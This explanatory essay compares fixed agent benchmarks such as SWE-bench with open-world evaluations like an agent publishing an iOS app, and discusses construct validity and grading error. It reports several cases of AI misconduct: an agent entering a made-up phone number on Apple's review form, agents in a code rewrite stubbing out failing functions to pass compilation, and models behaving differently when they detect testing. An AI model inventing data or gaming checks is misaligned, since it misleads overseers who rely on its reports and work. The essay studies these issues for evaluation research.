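# Open-world evaluations of AI agents and fixed benchmarks: reproducibility and long-term validity

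## What an agent evaluation consists of

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or files. Researchers test agents in two main ways. A fixed benchmark is a set of tasks, environments and grading rules that stays the same for every model. It usually has dozens or hundreds of tasks and a program that grades the results. An open-world evaluation consists of one or a few long, realistic tasks, which people judge mainly by closely studying what the agent did. Anyone with the files and the money can rerun a benchmark a year later and compare the scores, which is rarely possible with an open-world evaluation. But benchmark scores tend to become less accurate measures of the intended ability over time, even when the benchmark hasn't changed.

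Open-world evaluations and fixed benchmarks have the same parts. The model takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a file or press a button on its own. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and this loop repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. Many people call this software a harness, but usage is not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and this software together.

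A task is an instruction plus a rule for what counts as success. The environment is whatever the agent can read and change while it works, such as a folder of code, a mock airline booking system or the live internet. The budget limits the time, steps or money the agent may use. In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, Johnson and Helm (2026) put a single task at hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and note that one full pass over a benchmark can cost more than $2,000.

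While the agent works, the software logs its actions, the tools' outputs and its visible reasoning. A grader then decides whether the attempt succeeded by checking the log, the environment's final state, or both. The log and the final state can be inconsistent. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent says at the end of its log that the flight is booked, but the database contains no reservation.

The grader can be a program, another AI model or a person. Programs are fast and cheap and produce the same result every time, but they can reject a good answer in a form the programmer did not foresee. AI graders handle open-ended work better, but their grades for the same answer vary, so testers have to calibrate them against human judges. Human experts are the standard for both, but they are slow and expensive.

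On a benchmark, the verdicts add up to a score. Johnson and Helm define it as the agent's chance of success on a task, averaged over all the tasks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_M}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of tasks, and $p_1$ is the probability that the grader passes the agent's attempt at the first task, $p_2$ at the second, and so on. We use probabilities because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another. Testers estimate them from a limited number of attempts, such as the five per task used for each leaderboard entry on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

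### One task from SWE-bench

One task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, began as a bug report to Django, a Python web framework. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported a flaw in how Django checks new usernames. Django compares each name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should admit only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. But in Python the closing `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted names that ended in one. Replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text, fixes the flaw. The official fix changes two lines in one file.

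Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from repairs like this one, because each provides what is needed to test an agent: a written complaint, the code as it stood before, a correct solution, and tests that the project's own programmers wrote to confirm the solution. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept a pull request only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, and it changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests for each candidate before and after the fix and discarded any candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that in 2024 the company had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three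 to a task, and published the 500 that passed, including the username bug, as SWE-bench Verified.

The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. There are two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass after the repair. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must still pass afterward, which guards against repairs that break something else. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of the relevant test file from a later Django release, illustrates the first group. It lists names that Django must reject, including `o'connell`, `jean marc` and a name that ends in a line break. The old pattern accepts the name with the line break, so the test fails. The test passes once the pattern uses `\Z`, because Django then rejects that name.

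Grading is mechanical. The software:

1. resets the code to its state before the fix and installs it;
2. adds the hidden tests;
3. applies the agent's changes;
4. runs the tests and compares the results with the two lists.

The agent earns the point only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing result counts as a failure. The username bug is a fairly small task for SWE-bench. The median task has a 140-word description, just under 1,900 files of code, one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and its official fix changes about 15 lines.

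Johnson and Helm compare the logs of two agents that fixed the username bug with the same edit to the same two lines. The first agent wrote two scripts to reproduce the bug, which crashed because Django's settings were missing, then a third that tested only the pattern. It never ran Django's own tests, and it left all three scripts in the project when it submitted. The second agent confirmed the bug before editing the code, ran all 494 tests in Django's authentication suite afterward, and left no stray files. A grader that only runs tests on the edited code would score both agents the same, although a programmer would clearly prefer to work with the second.

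The score also depends on what surrounds the model. The first SWE-bench experiments had no agent loop. Software picked some files, and the model had to write the fix in one go. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved just under 2% of the tasks when a keyword search picked the files, and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the real fix had changed. For this reason, the SWE-bench website, whose main leaderboard mixes systems of every design, has a separate "Bash Only" setting for comparing models. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version and, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, upgraded its scaffold significantly in February 2026. It also uses only 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it could validate on its own machines. So two figures under the name "SWE-bench Verified" can come from different scaffolds and slightly different sets of tasks.

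Open-world evaluations differ from fixed benchmarks in both environment and scoring. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude manage a small office shop with real customers, stock and money. The environment included people who reacted to the agent, nobody could reset the shop to its starting state, and there was no hidden test to determine whether the agent ran it well.

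### Repeating a measurement and getting it right

Construct validity is how well a score measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where testers had to measure things that nobody can inspect directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, divides construct validity into several narrower questions. One is whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. The tasks in SWE-bench, for example, are repairs to 12 Python projects, which leave out much of software engineering. Other questions are whether the results predict how an agent will do at real work, and whether they agree with results from other tests of the same skill and differ from results on tests of unrelated skills.

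A procedure is reproducible if repeating it gives the same result, within expected chance variation. Textbooks on measurement usually call this reliability and often illustrate it with a bathroom scale. If someone steps on and off the scale ten times and reads the same weight each time, the measurement is reliable. In XYZ Homework's *Assessing the reliability of a measurement*, the person then holds a sack of potatoes. The readings are still consistent, but they all overstate the person's weight.

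Holding potatoes on a bathroom scale makes the reading wrong. A benchmark score is usually right, in that the agent did pass that share of the tasks, but there is doubt about what the score represents. A closer comparison is the nineteenth-century belief, described in Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate*, that the volume of a skull showed its owner's intelligence. A careful anatomist could measure the same skull many times, get nearly the same volume, and still learn nothing about intelligence. Benchmarks have the same problem because, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) observes, they measure abstract constructs indirectly and no definite metric exists for those constructs. Someone who doubts the scale's reading can put down the potatoes and try again, but there is no equivalent check for "software engineering ability".

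Long-term validity is whether a test keeps measuring the intended ability as models and the world change. Comparability over time is whether scores taken at different dates can be placed on one scale. Suppose a man weighs himself every January to track his body fat, and after some years takes up weightlifting. His weights are still comparable from year to year, but they are no longer a good guide to his body fat because he has also gained muscle. He can buy a device that measures fat directly, but he can't add its readings to his old chart. People who maintain benchmarks face a similar choice when a test stops measuring the intended ability. They can keep the test so that new scores remain comparable with old ones, or replace it with a more valid test and start a new record.

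### Why machine learning settled on shared tests

Shared tests became the norm because the field had fared badly without them. In the 1960s the US government asked John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, to assess research on machine translation. He concluded that people were more impressed by elegant theories than by working translations, and American funding dried up for decades. When the military research agency DARPA returned to the subject in the late 1980s, it gave every team the same task and the same public training data. The national standards institute, NIST, kept separate test data secret and scored the entries. The linguist Mark Liberman, who has written the history of this method, observed that error rates then fell by a fairly steady percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements. Researchers can detect a gain as small as one per cent only if everyone takes the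 same test.

The statistician David Donoho calls this arrangement the "secret sauce" of machine learning, a phrase that Kapoor and colleagues repeat, though they argue that benchmarks are not enough. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he lists its parts: a shared public dataset, a prescribed measure of performance, competitors who try to outdo each other, and a public leaderboard. The arrangement let strangers compete without trusting one another, and it let sponsors see whether the work they funded was making progress.

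SWE-bench follows this procedure with one important difference. NIST restricted access to its test data, while anyone can download the SWE-bench dataset, including the official fixes. The agent isn't given these fixes during a run, and the documentation labels the field that holds them with the advice "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem".

Many people now use evaluation scores to make decisions. Developers use them to judge whether a change has made an agent better or worse. Companies that build products on other companies' models run their own tests to choose between them. Anthropic estimates that a company with good tests can switch to a new model in days, while one without them needs weeks. Safety teams use scores to watch for dangerous levels of skill. OpenAI included tracking progress in autonomous software engineering in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for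 managing severe risks, and used SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of that progress. Kapoor and colleagues add that decisions about funding and regulation increasingly rely on such measurements.

Existing tests do not meet governments' needs very well. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the list of model capabilities in the European Union's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the Act, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. No questions dealt with evading human oversight or with self-replication. A review for the European Commission's research centre found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which summarises the review, advises against treating benchmark results alone as assurance of safety or capability.

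A score of 60% this year may not mean what 60% meant last year, even if the test has not changed, though all of these users assume it does. One reason is that a model may remember the answer, as with the username bug. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, only the task's identifier and a request to recite the task, the model reproduced the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the official fix. An agent built on a model that remembers the fix can pass the hidden tests by typing it in, while an agent whose model has never seen the fix has to find the faulty pattern and work out what is wrong with it.

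## What makes an evaluation open-world

Getting an app into Apple's App Store is harder to do from memory than fixing the username bug, because it depends on Apple's current forms, security checks and reviewers' judgement. Kapoor and colleagues chose it as the first task for CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project they started to run open-world evaluations regularly. They told an agent to build a simple iOS app and get it published.

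The app was simple because the evaluation mainly tested whether an agent could handle the paperwork of releasing it. SWE-bench and many other benchmarks already test coding. An iOS developer has to set up signing certificates (digital proof of who made the app), prepare screenshots and a description, write a privacy policy and publish it online, and answer compliance questionnaires. Apple's staff then review the app and may send it back with objections. The process often takes several days.

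The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with OpenClaw as the scaffold. OpenClaw is a configurable assistant program that can operate a browser and keep an agent running for days. The team kept most of its default settings so that the results would be close to what an ordinary user could expect. But they gave the agent nearly full control of a virtual Mac and had OpenClaw wake it every five minutes, instead of every 30, to check whether Apple had replied. The agent also had a Gmail account for writing to Apple, a GitHub account for storing its code and hosting the privacy policy, and an Apple Developer account.

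The agent succeeded if the app appeared in the App Store. The team also counted how often a person had to step in, and separated the unavoidable cases from those the agent should have managed alone. Apple requires a human to set up the developer account and release the finished app. The agent was responsible for everything else. It could message the team for help, and someone checked on it once a day in case it had stalled without telling anyone.

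Before the real attempt, the team did two dry runs to find faults in the set-up. The team stopped both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's review queue with test apps. Preparing the virtual Mac, the accounts and the logging took about eight hours of human work and $50 of model usage. The dry runs exposed several bugs in the scaffold, which the team fixed. During these runs, when a command hung because macOS was waiting for someone to click "Allow", the agent took a screenshot, found the button and simulated the click.

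In the real attempt, the agent needed about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple took ten days to approve it. The reviewers raised no objections, so the team never learned how the agent would have handled a rejection. The published app works, but its sound switch does nothing and its store page screenshot has obvious formatting errors.

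People stepped in five times. In an essay version of the paper, Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these interventions to Apple's requirements or to their own set-up:

- macOS blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, such as the one that approves a two-factor login, so a person had to click.
- A person had to log in to the Apple Developer account.
- OpenClaw's background process crashed, and someone restarted it.
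- The team had to approve the app's release.

The fifth intervention was the agent's fault. It could not find the credentials the team had given it earlier and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them. The agent searched its memory, did not try to log in, and then found that an access key for Apple's system was still in a hidden folder, which was enough to continue. Kapoor and colleagues attributed the problem to poor record-keeping over a long task, since the agent could use the credentials once it had found them.

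They also acknowledge that blaming the infrastructure for the crash was a judgement call. If "the agent" means the model and its scaffold together, as in Anthropic's guide to evaluations, then OpenClaw's crash was a failure of the agent, and the count of avoidable interventions rises from one to two.

The whole run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. The team thinks changes to the scaffold could cut the total by a factor of ten. The $1,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to what it costs an agent to publish an app, and the $25 figure is probably more relevant to the risk of automated spam in the App Store. The team worried about spam because a spammer would have to do the eight hours of preparation only once, so they told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing it.

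### What only the logs showed

A grader that checked the App Store for the app would have recorded only a pass, but the logs contained two things the team had not expected.

One was a false phone number. Apple asks for a contact number on its review form, and the agent had none. It had asked the team about the credentials, but this time it didn't ask and entered a plausible number from the range reserved for fiction. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team discovered the false number only when reading the logs in a later round. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent that sometimes asks for help and sometimes makes up data is different from one that always does the same thing, and that it is hard to predict which it will do.

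The other was a drop in the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Partway through the wait, without being told to, the agent handed the status checks to subagents, which did not need the full history of the task, and began keeping shorter daily memory files. At $35 an hour, ten full days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues from cases like this that an agent's final result gives little information about what matters in use, such as reliability and safety, because these depend on the whole course of its actions. The phone number supports the argument well. The app did reach the store, but the form that helped get it there contained a false statement. Someone deciding whether to let an agent fill in official forms would want to know about the false number at least as much as about the app.

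People reading logs can still miss things, because the record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than anyone can read closely. Kapoor and colleagues expect that they missed things in their own logs, and they published the logs so that others could look.

### Telling the agent about the test

AI models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The CRUX team considered hiding the test from the agent but decided to disclose it.

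Part of their reasoning was the practical point that a capable model may work out from small cues that it is being tested. CRUX also publishes its experiments, so a future agent could find a description of one while searching the web for something else. They also argued that awareness of the test matters less here than in tests of whether a model behaves well when it believes nobody is watching, where it is a serious problem. An agent that gets an app published has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested.

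Disclosure also let the team tell the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, but that it could freely hand over some obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots). They feared that without this explanation the agent might avoid asking for help even when it should, and so achieve less than it could.

The argument works for the main result, since the app is in the store. It works less well for what the team found in the logs. The team had told the agent that unnecessary requests would count against it, and the agent made up a phone number instead of requesting one. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their instructions may have encouraged this. The false number is therefore evidence of how the agent behaves under that instruction, and nobody knows how often it would invent one in ordinary use. Several more runs with different instructions might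 give an answer, but each would require another wait for Apple and give its reviewers another filler app to review.

### Five levels and five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues place open-world evaluations at the far end of a range of methods with five levels. Their essay gives examples of each:

1. **Question-and-answer tests**, such as MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. They check broad knowledge cheaply, but people rarely use AI by giving it multiple-choice questions.
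2. **Open-ended chat tests**, such as WildBench and Arena-Hard-Auto. The model writes its own reply, usually to a single message or in a short exchange.
3. **Agent benchmarks that grade only the outcome**, such as SWE-bench and WebArena, in which agents carry out tasks on websites that the testers host themselves.
4. **Agent benchmarks with log analysis**. The examples are work by the UK AI Security Institute and the time-horizon measurements of METR, a research group that estimates how long a task agents can complete. The tasks are still predefined and the environment is still closed, but researchers also examine how agents succeed or fail.
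5. **Open-world evaluations**.

The levels are ordered roughly by how much human work they require. A question-and-answer test requires little once someone has written it, while a single run of an open-world evaluation may require days of reading. As models approach the maximum score on the simpler tests, evaluators have a reason to move to the more laborious ones, though the simpler tests can still be useful.

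An evaluation can change level without any change to the task. The username bug is a level-three task when a program runs the hidden tests and reports a pass. Johnson and Helm came closer to level four when they compared the logs of two agents that had fixed the bug and found that only one had run Django's own tests. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, is designed for expert human graders, but people often report results from a version with an AI grader, which can move the evaluation to a lower level.

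To decide whether something belongs at the fifth level, Kapoor and colleagues ask about five dimensions:

- **Openness.** Does the agent work with live users, services or platforms, or in a sandbox (an environment closed off from the outside world)?
- **Length.** Would the task take a person days or weeks, over many steps that depend on one another?
- **Number of tasks.** Are there few enough tasks for people to study each one closely?
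- **Intervention.** May people help the agent past obstacles that are incidental to the ability under test, beyond setting up the environment?
- **Method of judgement.** Does the verdict rest mainly on close study of the logs, or on an average score?

No single answer settles the matter. The classification depends on the overall pattern.

Open-world evaluations allow human help because their goal is upper-bound elicitation, which means finding out the most an agent can do with ample budget and help past incidental obstacles. If a CAPTCHA stops an agent in the first minute of a task to publish an app, the testers don't learn whether it could have done the rest. A person can solve a CAPTCHA in one long run, but can't stand by for hundreds of benchmark tasks every time someone tests a new model. The upper bound is also useful as an early warning, because many agents may soon be able to do alone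 what an agent can do today only with help.

The App Store experiment fits most of the pattern. It was a single task on a live platform, and people could step in. Whether it was long enough is less clear. It lasted ten days, but the agent did its main work in 45 minutes and spent the rest of the time waiting for Apple. The length dimension concerns human effort, and a breathing-exercise app with a few forms may not take a person days. The main criterion of success was also a yes-or-no decision by Apple, and the close study of the logs was supplementary.

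### Long runs in a sandbox

In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts to play the 1990s children's game *Pokémon Red*. Kapoor and colleagues count *Claude Plays Pokémon* as an open-world evaluation, although the game ran in a sandbox with no customers, reviewers or live services.

David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who set Claude up to play Pokémon, wanted to see how it copes with working for a very long time. According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, he gave the model an overlay to help it interpret the screen and a way to read the game's memory, because it often misread the graphics. He did not program a route through the game, which would have shown only that Claude can follow instructions. The model wrote a paragraph of reasoning before it acted, so viewers could learn without a score by watching it form a mistaken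 belief and act on it for hours.

In other ways the project looks like a fixed benchmark. The game is the same every time and has a clear ending. Hershey has repeated the test with each major new Claude model since late 2024, and he called it a benchmark himself. He thought a slightly better model might finish the game and make the test uninteresting, but also that the test might keep teaching him things. A later Claude model has since finished the game.

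The dimension of intervention is also a problem. Kapoor and colleagues write that *Claude Plays Pokémon* involved human intervention, but in their overview of ten open-world evaluations they list the human role in it, and in four others, as set-up only. Their question about intervention explicitly excludes setting up the environment, so by their own account half of the ten evaluations don't meet this criterion.

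Another sandboxed example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude write one from scratch over two weeks, without internet access, for just under $20,000. The agents used automated tests to check their progress, and these tests also supplied much of the evidence that the finished compiler worked. Carlini says the agents worked without "active human intervention" and calls the project a "capability benchmark" that he has used across the whole Claude 4 series. On a strict reading, the project's only open-world features are that the task was long and that there was only one task.

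But Carlini intervened during those two weeks. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they all hit the same bug, and each fixed it and overwrote the others' work. He wrote a new test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with Claude's compiler. This gave each agent different bugs to work on. Near the end of the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic checks.

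Whether Carlini intervened, in Kapoor and colleagues' sense, by dividing the work among 16 agents depends on which ability he was testing, and can't be settled unless that is stated. If he was testing whether the agents could write a compiler, dividing the work was an incidental obstacle and he was right to remove it. But it is a large part of running a large software project, so if he was testing that ability, he did much of the job for them. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state exactly which ability they are measuring, and they cite this project as one whose result people disagreed about partly because that was unclear.

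### Real work that doubles as a test

Kapoor and colleagues also had to decide how to treat agents that accomplish something new during ordinary work. Their example is the search for security flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. They regard the search's main goal as fixing the browser rather than measuring the agent's abilities.

Anthropic reports that in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known security flaws. Anthropic wanted a harder and more realistic test, so it collected known flaws from older versions of Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of them, but some might have been in its training data, so the researchers could not tell how much the result meant. They then asked it to search the current version for flaws that nobody had reported.

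Over two weeks, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, including 22 security vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that Mozilla had fixed more than 100 of the bugs, including all 22 security flaws, so the work was useful. Anthropic then returned to testing, running several hundred trials to see whether Claude could turn the flaws it had found into working attacks. A trial counted as successful only if the attack read and wrote a file on the target machine.

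The same project contained a fixed set of old flaws, an open search, and a series of repeated trials with a simple criterion. The open search had a great advantage as a test, because no model could have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. But once Mozilla had repaired the flaws, the next model had to search a different version of Firefox, and a rerun on the old version would bring back the original worry that the model had seen the flaws in its training data.

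The 2026 rewrite of Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, is even harder to classify because it began as a test and became production work while the agents were running. Bun consisted of about 535,000 lines of Zig code, and its creator wanted to move it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Sumner (2026) recalls in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he first meant to spend a week testing whether a new Anthropic model could do the rewrite, and did not expect it to work. A few days later, a large share of Bun's tests were passing, and he decided to adopt the new code.

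Sumner's procedure resembled an open-world evaluation in several ways. He tried it on three files before running the agents on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he read their outputs and had Claude change the workflow when something went wrong. At one point the agents undid one another's work with commands that shelve or discard changes, so he had those commands banned. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, the agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, so he changed the instructions for the agents that reviewed the code. The final judgement came mostly from Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million checks and does not depend on the language Bun is written in.

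Sumner also discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a version of the model the company had not yet released. This is a reason to read his account with some care, though many of the other examples have the same problem, including the Pokémon and compiler projects, which Anthropic's own staff ran.

Kapoor and colleagues count work of this kind as an open-world evaluation if someone has systematically and publicly documented the agent's role. In their essay, they add that this includes what the agent did, what the human experts did, and how the work turned out. Bun has a good claim to qualify by that standard, and leaving it out would be hard to justify because their survey, which ends in March 2026, already includes a similar project. In that project, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to reimplement Next.js, a framework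 for building websites, and released the result for others to use.

Documentation is probably a better criterion than purpose. Purposes are often mixed, and Sumner's changed within days, but any reader can check whether a write-up separates the agent's work from the human's. The criterion is also demanding. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published open-world evaluation lacks at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measures, a record of human interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability. If they applied the condition strictly to everything, and not only to real work, their own list might be much shorter.

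### Realistic tasks in a fixed suite

Some benchmarks have tasks that are closer to most people's lives than anything in CRUX. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) started from more than 10 million requests people had made to personal AI assistants. Software grouped similar requests, an AI model described a typical scenario for each group, and developers turned scenarios into 100 tasks. Each task comes with a simulated workspace of emails, receipts, calendars and other files, some outdated or contradictory. In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant for a group dinner. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that it has a private booking that evening.

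ShellBench is nevertheless a fixed benchmark by almost any reading of the five dimensions. A task's content can be realistic even when nothing happens in its environment except what the agent does. The restaurant, for example, exists only in the files, so nobody there can answer the phone or give the table to someone else. The researchers collected 84,600 attempts at the 100 tasks, too many for a person to help each agent past its difficulties. An AI judge grades 90 of the tasks against checklists, and programs grade the other ten.

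Other benchmarks have the opposite combination. ClawBench, one of the 27 that Koc and colleagues compare, has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites. It is open on the first dimension, but it is not an open-world evaluation because it is still a large suite of fixed tasks. It shares one of the main weaknesses of open-world evaluations, since its websites can change between tests. Kapoor and colleagues note the same weakness in GAIA and AssistantBench, which also require internet access.

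### Whether the definition is too loose

The table sets the main cases against the five dimensions.

| Case | Live setting? | Human effort | Tasks | Help during the run | Main basis of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Store experiment | Yes | Unclear | 1 | Five interventions | Publication, then the logs |
| *Claude Plays Pokémon* | No | About 25 hours for most children | 1 | None, according to the survey's overview | Watching the run |
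| C compiler | No | Large | 1 | New tests and checks | Test suites and close study |
| Firefox search | Yes, a current product | Large | 1 | People checked early reports | Confirmed flaws |
| Bun rewrite | Partly, a real product on private machines | About a year for a small team | 1 | Changes to the workflow | Test suite and AI review |
| ShellBench | No | Small | 100 | None | Checklists and programs |

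Only the number of tasks separates the first five rows from ShellBench. Human effort comes close, although *Pokémon Red* takes a child about 25 hours and nobody has measured the App Store task. The other three columns show no consistent difference. In practice, "open-world evaluation" often means one long task described in detail, whether or not it took place in the open world.

Critics can fairly complain that there is no clear rule for what counts as an open-world evaluation. A company could publish a flattering demonstration and call it one, and critics would have no rule to cite against it. General claims about open-world evaluations are also false for some of them. For instance, they are supposed to be hard to repeat, but Hershey and Carlini have each given the same task to successive Claude models.

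Kapoor and colleagues reply that they left the criteria flexible on purpose. In their view, the line between a complex benchmark task and an open-world evaluation is rarely sharp, and a strict rule would not sharpen it, because the same task can fall on either side depending on how people run and score it. They offer a "rough taxonomy" and don't claim that evaluations at the fifth level are always more informative than benchmarks. They see the two as complementary, since an open-world evaluation might show which tasks agents still can't do, and someone could then turn those into a benchmark.

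The reply is reasonable as long as nothing important depends on the label. There is no official list of open-world evaluations, and classifying a borderline case either way does little harm. The second CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents work on the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. That description is useful, and calling the study open-world adds little to it.

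The individual dimensions are more useful, because each weakness that Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge comes from one of them. In a live setting, the environment changes, and an agent with internet access may find a solution online that was not there a year earlier. With only one or a few runs, chance variation can be larger than the difference between two models, so the results can't show which is better. Human help makes it hard to tell how much the agent achieved by itself. Judging an agent's work from its logs takes expertise and time, and the people reading them may miss things. Carlini's compiler project avoided the first problem, because its agents had no internet access, but a single two-week run still can't show whether another model would have done better.

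## How a benchmark score departs from the ability it names

Benchmarks avoid most of the weaknesses of open-world evaluations because testers can run the same tasks hundreds of times and compare the results. But rerunning a benchmark doesn't show whether its score measures the right thing. Many people will take a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified to mean that an agent can fix about 60% of ordinary software bugs. That is true only if the grader is right and the tasks and test conditions resemble ordinary work. Researchers who checked these assumptions in 2025 and 2026 found that they often fail, sometimes by a wide margin.

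### Constructs and the numbers that stand for them

Social scientists call an ability like "software engineering" a construct, meaning something researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking to computer science. They distinguish a construct from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into a number. Every operationalisation involves assumptions, and people make mistakes when they forget those assumptions and treat the number as the construct itself.

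For example, some American health systems wanted to offer extra support to the patients with the greatest need for care. Need is hard to measure, so their software predicted each patient's future costs instead. But costs depend on access to care as well as on health, and Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected for support were Black. Better cost predictions would not have solved the problem, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. Passing a set of hidden tests is a similar proxy for software engineering ability. It is easy to record and clearly related to the ability, but other things affect it too.

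Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Four also appear in *Measuring what Matters*: coverage, prediction, agreement with related tests, and agreement with unrelated tests. The other three are whether the scores look plausible to someone who knows the field, whether they support what researchers have good reason to believe (for instance, that longer repairs are harder), and what happens when people use the scores to make decisions.

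A benchmark can do well on some aspects of validity and badly on others, so Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree. Many benchmark developers don't discuss it at all. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

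In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) mainly question whether a benchmark's tasks cover the whole ability. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. It has rooms for carrots and for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks of "general" language understanding or vision to this museum. Any dataset is finite, and its creators often build it from whatever they have to hand, so a score on it can't represent ability in general. Shared tests began with narrow practical jobs such as speech recognition, where the test closely resembled the job. Claims about what the tests measured later became much broader, but the tests remained collections of particular tasks.

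Raji and colleagues object to some of the claims people base on benchmarks, though they do not deny that benchmarks are useful. The claim that an agent repaired 60% of a set of bugs in 12 Python projects is modest, and depends mostly on the grader being accurate. To claim that the agent can do 60% of a software engineer's work, one must also assume that the bugs are typical of that work, which they are not.

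### A simple model of grading errors

Even the modest claim can be wrong if the grader makes mistakes. A little algebra shows how much difference they make. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent truly solves. The grader wrongly rejects a share $f$ of these true solutions, so they contribute $p(1-f)$ to the score. The agent fails to solve the remaining $1-p$ of the tasks, but the grader wrongly passes a share $c$ of them, which adds $(1-p)c$. The observed score $s$ is the sum:

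$$s = p(1-f) + (1-p)c$$

The four agents in this table are invented. They all score 60%, but the share of tasks they truly solve ranges from 40% to 75%.

| Invented agent | Truly solved ($p$) | True solutions rejected ($f$) | Unsolved tasks passed ($c$) | Score ($s$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| D | 40% | 10% | 40% | 60% |

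The formula can also be written as $s = c + p(1-f-c)$. An agent that can't do any of the tasks scores $c$, and a perfect agent scores $1-f$. If both error rates are 10%, all scores fall between 10% and 90%, and raising $p$ by ten percentage points raises the score by only eight.

Someone who knew both error rates could calculate the true share, $p = (s-c)/(1-f-c)$. This is rarely possible in practice, because experts would have to regrade both passes and failures to measure the rates, which can also differ between agents. Suppose the grader rejects 10% of true solutions from two agents. The first solves 60% of the tasks and the grader accepts 5% of its failures, so it scores 56%. The second solves only 50% but scores 60% and ranks first, because the grader accepts 30% of its failures. The second agent may be better at making bad work look finished.

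Wrong rejections also become a larger share of recorded failures as agents improve. If a grader rejects 10% of correct solutions and passes no incorrect ones, an agent that solves half the tasks will have 55 recorded failures per hundred tasks, five of which are correct solutions. An agent that solves 90% will have 19 recorded failures, nine of which are correct solutions, so anyone studying why it fails would spend nearly half their time on correct work.

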